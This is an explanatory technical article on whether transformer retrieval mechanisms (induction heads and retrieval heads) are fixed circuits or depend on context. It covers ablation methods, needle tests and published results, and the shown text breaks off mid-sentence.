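# Whether transformer retrieval mechanisms are fixed circuits or context-dependent components

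## What is in-context retrieval, and what could "fixed" mean?

In-context retrieval means finding information in the input and using it in the output. For example, someone might paste a contract into a chatbot and ask for the notice period, which is on page forty. The chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that continues text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. The characteristic part of a transformer is the attention head, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In the contract example, attention heads bring the notice period from page forty into the answer.

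Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, disagree about how constant this machinery is. Some hold that the same few heads retrieve information whatever the text. Others hold that the heads involved change with the prompt, and even from one generated token to the next. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "fixed", which covers at least five different claims.

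### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is several thousand entries long in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at any depth equals the original plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the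 last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Engineers usually implement a layer's heads as one large matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running the heads independently and summing their outputs. Researchers can therefore study what a single head contributes, and remove that contribution while leaving the other heads in its layer unchanged. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a relatively small open model that retrieval researchers often use, has 1,024 heads.

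### Inside one attention head

A head has four weight matrices, which training sets: query ($W_Q$), key ($W_K$), value ($W_V$) and output ($W_O$). Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the current position $i$ and $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, which is either earlier or the same. Leaving aside layer normalisation and the way models encode word order, the head first computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ for each position, and turns their dot products into attention weights:

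$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The exponentials and the division (together, the softmax function) make the weights positive and make them sum to one, so a head always spends its whole budget of attention somewhere. The head then takes a weighted sum of value vectors $W_V x_j$ and passes it through the output matrix:

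$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The result $h_i$ goes into the residual stream at position $i$.

The four matrices work in two pairs. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head reads from. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given what it reads. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment on a transformer that has attention heads but no MLPs. If we record every attention weight in one run and hold those weights fixed in a second run, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. All of such a model's non-linear response to context therefore comes from where the heads read.

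How strongly a head attends to a word may not match how much it contributes to the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with a question whose answer is the name "Yuki" and a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. In their example, one head puts an attention weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing that favours "Yuki". A second head puts a weight of only 0.08 there but pushes the answer strongly towards "Yuki", so anyone who looked only at attention weights would credit the wrong head.

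Heads in later layers can also use the output of earlier heads. An induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, depends on an earlier head in this way. Researchers therefore study circuits, meaning subsets of a model's components and connections that account for a given behaviour. (The QK and OV "circuits" are different, because they are parts of a single head.) The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguishes task-level circuit discovery, which averages over a dataset of prompts to find one circuit for a whole task, from query-level discovery, which looks for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt.

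### Retrieval, recall and the needle test

In-context retrieval takes an answer from the input, whereas parametric recall takes it from knowledge stored in the model's weights, also called parameters, during training. For example, a model can use parametric recall to say which country Paris is in without being given a document. In ordinary use the two mix, and a correct answer about a well-known fact doesn't show which of them produced it.

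The needle test checks whether a model retrieves a fact from its context or recalls it from training. It hides one fact, the needle, in a long irrelevant text, the haystack, and asks the model for it. The best-known version comes from Gregory Kamradt, who ran it in November 2023. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* describes his haystack as a collection of Paul Graham's essays about startups, and his needle as a sentence recommending that a visitor to San Francisco "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day". The model was then asked, "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" Testers vary the length of the haystack and the depth at which they insert the needle. Because a model could guess an answer like this one without reading the haystack, some researchers prefer needles that no training text could contain. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*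 (2026) uses a passphrase of five random characters, newly generated for each prompt.

Transformers suit this task because a head with full attention can access the key and value of every earlier token. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes the strength of full attention as "nearly lossless recall". *VTCBench* (2025) points out that the plain version of the test checks simple retrieval, not whether a model understands a long text. Harder versions use several needles, distracting near-matches, or facts that the model has to link. In NoLiMa, one of these harder benchmarks, the question and the needle share no direct wording, so matching words is not enough. Models can also fail the test for reasons other than being unable to find the needle. Anthropic attributed many of Claude 2.1's failures to reluctance to answer from a sentence that looked out of place.

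### Switching a component off

Watching where a head attends does not establish that the model needs it. For that, researchers use ablation: they switch a component off, or replace its output with something uninformative, and measure what the model loses. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a set of components $S$ on a prompt $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

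where $f$ is the model, $M$ is some measure of performance such as the logit of the right answer, and $\tilde h$ is whatever the experimenter puts in place of the components' normal output. The choice of $\tilde h$ matters a good deal.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and a vector of zeros can push later layers into states that don't occur in normal use. Damage after zero ablation may reflect that disruption rather than the loss of information the head was carrying. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average over many prompts, which keeps the model closer to normal but removes less information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes information that varies across the prompts and preserves information that is constant across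 them. If every prompt in the averaging set contained the same sandwich sentence, the average could still contain the sandwich information, and a head that retrieves it might look unnecessary.

Activation patching replaces the component's output with its output from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that store the language. For retrieval, one could run the model on a document with a burrito instead of a sandwich in the needle, then copy one head's output into the run with the sandwich. If the answer changes to "burrito", the head carries the identity of the food.

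Patching from an altered prompt into the original one tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching from the original into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The answers can differ because models contain backup heads, which take over when the usual head fails. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour, ablating one of them may change little, even if that head contributed heavily before. This complicates a dispute about which heads are responsible, because the ablation itself can change which heads produce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result supports conclusions only about the prompts in the experiment. No single set of prompts can therefore establish that a head retrieves "in every context".

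### Five claims behind one word

Someone who calls a retrieval mechanism fixed may mean any of these:

1. The weights do not change while the model is in use.
2. The same heads do the work on every prompt.
3. The same heads are active at every generated token.
4. The same algorithm runs, even if different heads run it.
5. The same heads appear when developers train the model further, or train it again from scratch.

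A transformer's weights do stay constant in ordinary use, and nobody in this debate contests that. The exceptions are methods such as test-time training, which updates some of the weights as the model reads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that changing the prompt can adapt a transformer to translation, arithmetic or question answering without retraining. But knowing that the weights are constant tells us very little about which heads are active, as the sandwich example shows.

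Suppose the model is answering Kamradt's question with the words "Eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park". Imagine a head whose QK circuit gives a high score when the current position signals that a food comes next and the earlier position holds the name of a food. After "Eat a", let the needle's "sandwich" score 5, the first token of the document score 3, and every other token score low enough to ignore. The softmax gives "sandwich" a weight of $e^5/(e^5+e^3)$, about 0.88. The head writes "sandwich" into the residual stream, and the model outputs it. At the next step, the current token is "sandwich" and the query no longer signals that a food comes next. The score of the needle's "sandwich" drops to 0, and its weight falls to about 0.05. The other 0.95 goes to the document's first token, which often receives attention that serves no purpose. The weight matrices are the same at both steps,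 and so is the key of the needle's "sandwich", since later tokens cannot affect earlier positions. The head's activity changed with the context while its weights stayed constant, just as a sorting program does different things to different lists while its code stays the same.

With a random passphrase as the needle, the same head would probably stay idle, and some other head would have to retrieve the characters. That would contradict the claim that the same heads work on every prompt. This claim is logically separate from the one about generated tokens. If one head always retrieved the first half of an answer and another always retrieved the second half, the same pair would serve every prompt, but neither head would be active throughout the answer. Task-level circuit discovery is a poor test of either claim because it averages over prompts and returns one circuit whether or not the prompts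 share one.

Retrieval could use a fixed algorithm even if different heads carry it out on different prompts. For example, each head could find the place in the input that matches the question, then copy what is there. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examines whether the algorithm changes during training when heads join or leave a circuit. The claim that an algorithm is fixed is more informative when the algorithm is described more specifically. "Find the relevant words and use them" describes almost any successful retrieval, so finding that it stays the same would tell us little.

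A mechanism could survive any amount of further training and still look different in a new model trained from scratch. Further training starts from the existing weights, so researchers can check whether the head at a given layer and position still does what it did before. Training from scratch starts from new random weights. Because the outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, their order carries no meaning, and the seventh head in one model need not correspond to the seventh head in another. Researchers therefore have to match heads by what they do or represent. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare heads across independently initialised training runs.

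### The two accounts

The fixed-set account goes back to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They argue that a small set of retrieval heads is largely responsible for retrieval from long texts, and that later versions of a model reuse the base model's retrieval heads. Retrieval heads are those that score high on a measure of copying requested information from the input. In the strictest version of the account, the same heads work on every prompt and at every token, and they persist through further training. Wu and colleagues make a weaker claim, describing retrieval heads as "dynamically activated", with the strongest active in every context and weaker ones active only in some.

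*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a context-dependent account of retrieval. It distinguishes static retrieval heads, which have the highest scores averaged over many test prompts, from the heads active at a particular generation step. A head counts as active at a step if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model generates. Lin, Li and colleagues object to relying on a fixed set because averages can mislead. A head that dominates over thousands of steps may be inactive at the step that matters, and a head with a low average may be irreplaceable there. On their account, the active heads vary from token to token, and a list of static heads is not an adequate substitute for them. This is compatible with constant weights and a constant algorithm, and it implies nothing about retraining.

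Stated this way, the accounts overlap more than their labels suggest, and each has a version that is trivially true. A fixed set always exists if it can include all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and the mechanism always varies if one head switching off for one token counts as a change. The substantive disagreement is about whether a small, fixed set of heads causes retrieval across contexts. Suppose researchers pick a few dozen heads by their average scores on one collection of prompts. On the fixed-set account, ablating those heads should stop retrieval on quite different prompts, at each token of the answer. Some retrieval should survive if the context-dependent account is right, and ablating the heads active at each step should do more damage than ablating the same number from the original list.

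## How does an induction circuit copy from context?

An induction circuit copies text that appeared earlier in the input. It is probably the best-understood retrieval mechanism in language models, so it is a good case for testing whether knowing an algorithm is enough to identify the heads that run it. Copying is also a large part of ordinary prediction. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, appear earlier in their 4,000-token context.

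### Two heads and four tokens

In the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token, a model that continues the pattern should output B. The circuit that does this needs two heads in different layers.

The earlier head in the circuit is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream, in different directions from those that hold the current token. In the sequence A B C A, the vector at B contains both B and "preceded by A". The vector at C contains "preceded by B", and the vector at the second A contains "preceded by C".

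The later one is the induction head. At the second A, its query encodes the current token, while its keys encode the marks. Only the position of B carries a mark that matches. Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the vectors of the two tokens and $M$ for the previous-token head's OV circuit, $W_O W_V$. If we ignore everything else in the residual stream, the vector at B is $e_B + M e_A$, and the induction head's raw attention score from the second A to B is

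$$q_4 \cdot k_2 = (W_Q e_A)\cdot(W_K e_B) + (W_Q e_A)\cdot(W_K M e_A)$$

The term with $e_B$ compares A with B and contributes little in an induction head. The term with $M e_A$ compares the current token with the token before B. Training shapes the matrices so that this term is large whenever those two tokens are the same, whichever token it is.

Suppose the match scores 6 and the other three positions score 0. The softmax then gives B a weight of $e^6/(e^6+3)$, or 0.99. In a 10,000-token document, the same scores would give B a weight of only 0.04, so copying over long distances needs a much stronger match.

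The induction head's OV circuit now reads B's identity from that position and raises the logit of B. Once the model has output B, the current token is B, the matching mark is at C, and the head copies C. The circuit can reproduce a long passage this way, one token at a time. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head typically attends to the first token of the input and contributes almost nothing.

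### Why one layer is not enough

The circuit depends on composition, in which a head in a later layer uses the output of a head in an earlier one. Here the earlier head's output enters through the induction head's keys, so researchers call this form of composition K-composition.

Without composition, the vector at B holds only B and perhaps its position. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A share no information at the start, so a head cannot connect them. A one-layer model can still use statistics from training, for example by learning that "Francisco" often follows "San" and attending from "San" to any earlier "Francisco". That doesn't help with two tokens that appear together for the first time in the current document. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer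 would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve the task. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough even for versions of the task that match several preceding tokens instead of one.

An induction circuit can also work without K-composition. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position, 1, to the second A. The induction head shifts this position forward by one and attends to position 2, where B is. Both versions copy B, but the earlier head plays a quite different role in each. Whether they count as the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

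### Measuring induction

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that the model can't use what it learned about which words go together.

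Most studies score only the attention half of this definition. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, show a model $N$ tokens followed by the same $N$ tokens again, and compute

$$I = \frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is again the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. For the sequence A B C D A B C D, $N$ is 4 and the sum covers the attention from positions 5, 6 and 7. At position 5 the current token is A, and the score counts the attention to position 2, where the first B is. At positions 6 and 7 it counts the attention to the first C and the first D. If these weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the induction score is 0.7. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score 0.17 on this sequence, and less than 0.001 with $N=1{,}000$, the length that Bajaj and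 colleagues use.

A head with a high prefix-matching score does not always copy. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. A score based only on attention would count these as induction heads. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) therefore multiplies the prefix-matching score by a copying score, which measures how much the head's output favours the right token. The OV circuit also matters when tracing heads back to the training examples that produced them. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a score based on the QK circuit alone was worse than one based on the whole head at finding the examples that promote induction.

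### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as models predicting tokens better the later they come in a text. They measured this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a short window early in training. Induction heads formed in the same window. A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and a drop of 0.4 nats multiplies the correct token's probability by about 1.5. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the repeated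 name "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", as one would expect from a copying mechanism, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues also intervened, because two events that coincide may share a cause. They altered the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding token, which gives a single layer the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. With this change, one-layer models, which normally showed little in-context learning, acquired it, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. They then ablated individual heads and found that almost all the in-context learning in small models without MLPs came from induction heads.

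The evidence is weaker for larger models. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues judged the causal evidence strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only moderate that they account for most of it, since heads and MLPs may interact. For their largest models, with up to 13 billion parameters, they had no full set of ablations and at most 15 training snapshots, so the evidence was mainly correlational. They also raised a serious alternative explanation, that models might learn to compose layers in general at that point in training. Induction heads would then form alongside other mechanisms that matter as much or more.

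### Few-shot learning relies on other heads

"In-context learning" more often means few-shot learning, in which a prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples and the model applies it to a new case. Given "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", the model should answer "dry". An induction head that copies literally can't produce this answer, because "dry" isn't in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. For the antonym prompt, a head would score high if its average output made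 "dry" more likely even though the shuffled prompt paired "hot" with "small".

They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5–15%. The scores were still correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating many high-induction heads will also remove some function-vector heads.

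Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations of each type of head while leaving the top 2% of the other type intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the gap widened with model size. The result reversed on the 2022 measure, which compares early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage on that measure than removing function-vector heads, though this difference shrank with size.

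This is good evidence against treating induction heads as the main cause of few-shot learning in larger models, but much weaker evidence against their role in retrieval, because many few-shot tasks require the model to work out an answer that the prompt does not contain. In Pythia, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw function-vector heads turn into induction heads.

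### How many heads does copying take?

If the standard score found all the heads that matter, ablating the top few should stop a model from copying. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested this with a list of heads derived in a different way. The method uses only the model's weights. It takes the matrix $W$ through which one head writes to the residual stream and the matrix $R$ through which a later head reads from it, and computes

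$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the overall size of a matrix. $C$ is high when the later head reads from the directions that the earlier head writes to. Wang then grouped heads that were unusually strongly coupled. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, one such community of 30 contained all five heads with the highest induction scores.

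Wang gave GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The average loss was 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, so copying lowered the loss by 12.40 nats. Replacing the outputs of the top five induction heads with their averages removed 60.8% of this gain. Doing the same to the whole community removed 94.7%, while doing it to random sets of 30 heads from elsewhere in the model removed 2.4%.

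One previous-token head had the strongest coupling to the keys of all five induction heads, yet ablating it alone reduced the gain by only 1.9%. Ablating the other 24 heads in the community reduced it by 13.5%, and ablating all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%, far more than the sum. Wang attributes this to redundancy like that provided by backup heads. Several heads that can each write the "preceded by" mark would produce this pattern, though the ablations do not establish what the spare heads do.

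Wang repeated the test on other models, with the following shares of the copying gain destroyed:

| Model | Heads in the community | Top five induction heads ablated | Whole community ablated | Same number of random heads from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
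| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium gives the clearest result. About an eighth of its heads account for nearly all the copying, while ablating random heads has almost no effect and ablating the five highest-scoring heads has little. The results for larger models are harder to interpret. In Pythia-2.8B the community includes 43% of all heads, and in GPT-2 large even random ablations do considerable damage. Wang also tested GPT-Neo-125M but treats the result as a caveat, because random ablations destroyed most of the gain. Part of the contrast between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large comes from always ablating five heads, which is 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small and 0.7% in GPT-2 large. The communities are also not entirely specific to copying. Ablating all 30 heads in GPT-2 small's community raised its loss on ordinary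 text by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 for the five induction heads.

Results from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters also suggest that copying depends on many heads spread across the model. Bajaj and colleagues presented 500 random words followed by a repeat of one word from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had originally come next. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma favoured that word. In Qwen, its probability was 0.0042 after they removed one top induction head and 0.0002 after they removed 100. In Mistral, it fell from 0.043 to 0.014. The decline was gradual and uneven, and removing heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers lowered the probability less than removing them from across the whole model. Removing random heads usually raised it.

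These effects are real but small in absolute terms, since picking one of the 500 words at random would give each a probability of 0.002. The top-ranked heads may also not differ much from the others. Bajaj and colleagues report that most heads in a model had similar induction scores, and that the average across all heads was 0.26 to 0.54, which is surprisingly high for this measure.

Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no preference for the next word, with or without ablation. But when the prompt included worked examples of repeating a list of 14 letters, ablating induction heads impaired Llama and Qwen more than ablating random heads did. Whether a head measurably contributes to copying can therefore depend on the prompt.

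The shortfall remains when heads are chosen differently. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which copying gives a wrong answer. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, shows three of the four possible combinations and asks for the fourth. Copying from the closest example might give "wug-or-um", where the definitions require "wug-or-nak". Six of the 17 models strongly preferred the copied answer. Yang and colleagues selected the five heads that most favoured this answer by their effect on the logits, not by their attention. Disabling these heads weakened the preference without removing it. Blocking attention from the answer position to the misleading ending had a far larger effect, so other routes must have carried much of the information.

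The number of heads involved also depends on how developers build and train a model. Godey and Artzi added an output component that can point directly to an earlier token and copy it, and the models then relied on fewer induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that some heads' induction scores rose while others fell sharply in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, but that the scores mostly moved in the same direction in a 14-million-parameter model.

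### Copying matters more later in the text

Experiments on short prompts may underestimate induction heads, because longer texts offer more material to copy. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ablation at each position in a 4,096-token context. They compared a standard 3-billion-parameter model with two variants. The depth-grown model started with four layers and grew during training by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers, which then developed separately. The looped model applied one block of layers twice in each pass.

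Kapl and colleagues ablated 9% of the heads in each model, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads while protecting the top 2% of the other type. The damage from removing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, but the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. Induction heads eventually became more important for predicting later tokens in the depth-grown and looped models, while function-vector heads remained more important throughout in the standard model. Function-vector heads also mattered more for few-shot tasks in all three models.

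This helps explain why Yin and Steinhardt's two measures disagreed. The 2022 measure subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so damage that is equal at both cancels out. Removing function-vector heads does roughly the same damage at both positions and barely changes the measure, while removing induction heads changes it clearly.

The depth-grown model also shows how a copying mechanism can spread to many heads. Its twelve strongest induction heads came from four heads in the original four-layer model, with ten of the twelve coming from just two. After duplication, the copies trained independently but kept their induction behaviour.

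Researchers therefore understand the induction algorithm much better than they know the full set of heads that implements it in a given model. The standard score finds heads that copy but misses helper and backup heads, and the few top-scoring heads may account for most of the copying or very little of it. This matters for the dispute over fixed retrieval heads because, if a model still retrieves after researchers ablate a short list of heads, the context may have activated different heads or the list may have been too short.

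## Do long-context models have a fixed set of retrieval heads?

Repeating a sequence only requires a model to continue a pattern, but answering a question about a long document also requires it to find the right passage. Wu and colleagues looked for attention heads that do this in eleven models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen) and found a small set of them in every model. They released the first version of their paper in April 2024 and presented the final one at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

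### The copy-based retrieval score

The score measures how much of the needle a head copies into the answer. At each step of the answer, a head counts as copying if it passes the test that Lin and colleagues later used for active heads: the needle token it attends to most is the one the model generates. For one test, the score of head $h$ is

$$s_h = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of those that the head copied.

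Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park at noon", with one token per word, and the model repeats all ten words. A head that attends most to the word being copied at nine of the ten steps scores 0.9. A head that does so only for "Dolores" and "Park" scores 0.2. A head that attends most to "sandwich" at every step scores 0.1, because that word matches the output only once.

The score depends only on which position gets the most attention. A head with a weight of 0.3 on the right word gets full credit if no other position gets more, while a head with 0.45 on the right word and 0.5 on the document's first token gets none, although it may write more of the answer into the residual stream. The score also does not include the OV circuit, so it doesn't measure whether the head writes anything useful. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*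 (2025) adds that a score for strict copying may miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a passage.

### The results of 600 needle tests

Wu and colleagues used three combinations of question, needle and haystack. They ran each one at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 depths, for about 600 tests per model. They checked by hand that the model couldn't answer the questions from its own knowledge. They averaged each head's score over all the tests and classified a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

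Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified as retrieval heads, which would be 31 to 61 heads in a model with 1,024. This share was about the same in models of quite different sizes. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied from the needle, and most of the rest did so rarely. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of heads had an average score above 0.5.

The list also seems stable under repeated testing. The ranking of the top heads changed during the first tests, then mostly settled. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of needles from 10 to 100 for Mistral 7B, they detected the same heads. This is good evidence that the average is reliable for this kind of test, but weaker evidence about retrieval in general. The 600 tests vary length and depth far more than content, and all reward repeating a sentence word for word.

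Related models share their retrieval heads to a large extent. Wu and colleagues correlated the scores of all heads in one model with those in another:

| Pair of models | Correlation of retrieval scores |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its version with further training on long texts | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model probably built from it | 0.91 |
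| Models from different families | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The high correlations support the claim that a base model already contains its retrieval heads and that later versions reuse them. Llama-2-7B is the clearest case, since its developers trained it on texts of only about 4,000 tokens. The low correlations between families are much less informative because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two families could use the same retrieval algorithm and still show a correlation near zero.

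### What a model loses without its retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues then masked heads in order of their scores and compared the effect with masking random heads, testing on needles they had not used to choose the heads. In Llama-2-7B-80K, a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, masking the top 20 heads reduced needle accuracy to 63.6%, compared with 94.7% after masking 20 random heads. Masking about 50 top heads, roughly 5% of the total, brought the needle score below 50 in every model they tested this way, while random masking did much less harm. Masking the top heads also did more harm than random masking in Jamba, a hybrid that combines attention with another way of storing past text.

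With the top retrieval heads masked, the Llama model answered the San Francisco question with a fluent but invented suggestion to go to the beach, so it had not lost its general ability to write. This is less clear when the top 100 are masked. In one published example, the model then responded to a question about a desert with glowing sands by writing a garbled sentence about gnomes and caverns, whereas it gave a sensible answer with 100 random heads masked.

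Wu and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to test other tasks. For extractive question answering, they had GPT-4 write questions about paragraphs from recent news articles. They also used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They ran both with and without chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The question-answering score is F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The GSM8K and MMLU scores are percentages of correct answers.

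| Task | No masking | 50 retrieval heads masked | 100 retrieval heads masked | 50 random heads masked | 100 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive question answering | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, chain-of-thought | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
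| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

The clearest result is in question answering, where masking 100 retrieval heads cut the score by over 40%, while masking random heads had almost no effect. This shows that retrieval heads matter outside the needle test, although the two tasks are similar because question answering here also involves copying a phrase from a text.

Wu and colleagues attribute the chain-of-thought results to the model's need to look back at the question. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Without its top 100 retrieval heads, the model missed "3 sprints 3 times a week", made up other numbers and answered 360 metres instead of 540. The explanation is plausible, but masking random heads also more than halved the GSM8K score, so damage to almost any heads harms long chains of reasoning. The answer-only result on GSM8K shows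 very little, because the model's score was only 2.5% to begin with and could hardly fall. MMLU is a better comparison. Masking retrieval heads hardly affected the score when the model answered directly from what it knew, but reduced it to the level of four-option guessing when the model had to reason first. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, scores were below 20 in every condition, and masking retrieval heads lowered them by less than three points.

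### What the heads attend to when the model is wrong

Models sometimes fail needle tests even when no heads are masked, and Wu and colleagues sorted these failures into three types. In wrong extraction, the retrieval heads attend to an irrelevant part of the haystack, and the model bases its answer on that text. In incomplete retrieval, the heads miss part of the needle, and the answer might include going to Dolores Park but omit the sandwich. In hallucination, the model makes up an answer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the retrieval heads attend mainly to the first tokens of the input, as attention heads often do when no token is relevant to them.

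Wu and colleagues conclude that the activation of retrieval heads explains whether a model is faithful to its input. This is partly true by definition, because a head only counts as active when the model outputs a token from the needle, so almost no head can be active while the model writes "Golden Gate Bridge". The attention to the first tokens is separate, more useful evidence. It suggests that the heads did not find the needle in these cases, rather than that they found it and later layers overrode the result. It doesn't show why they failed, which could depend on earlier heads that prepare their queries and keys.

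### Only some of the heads are always active

A retrieval score of 0.5 can mean quite different things. One head might copy the whole needle in half of the tests and nothing in the others. A second might copy half of the needle in every test. Wu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, activation frequency, which is the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. If $s_{h,t}$ is the score of head $h$ in test $t$ and there are $T$ tests, the two measures are

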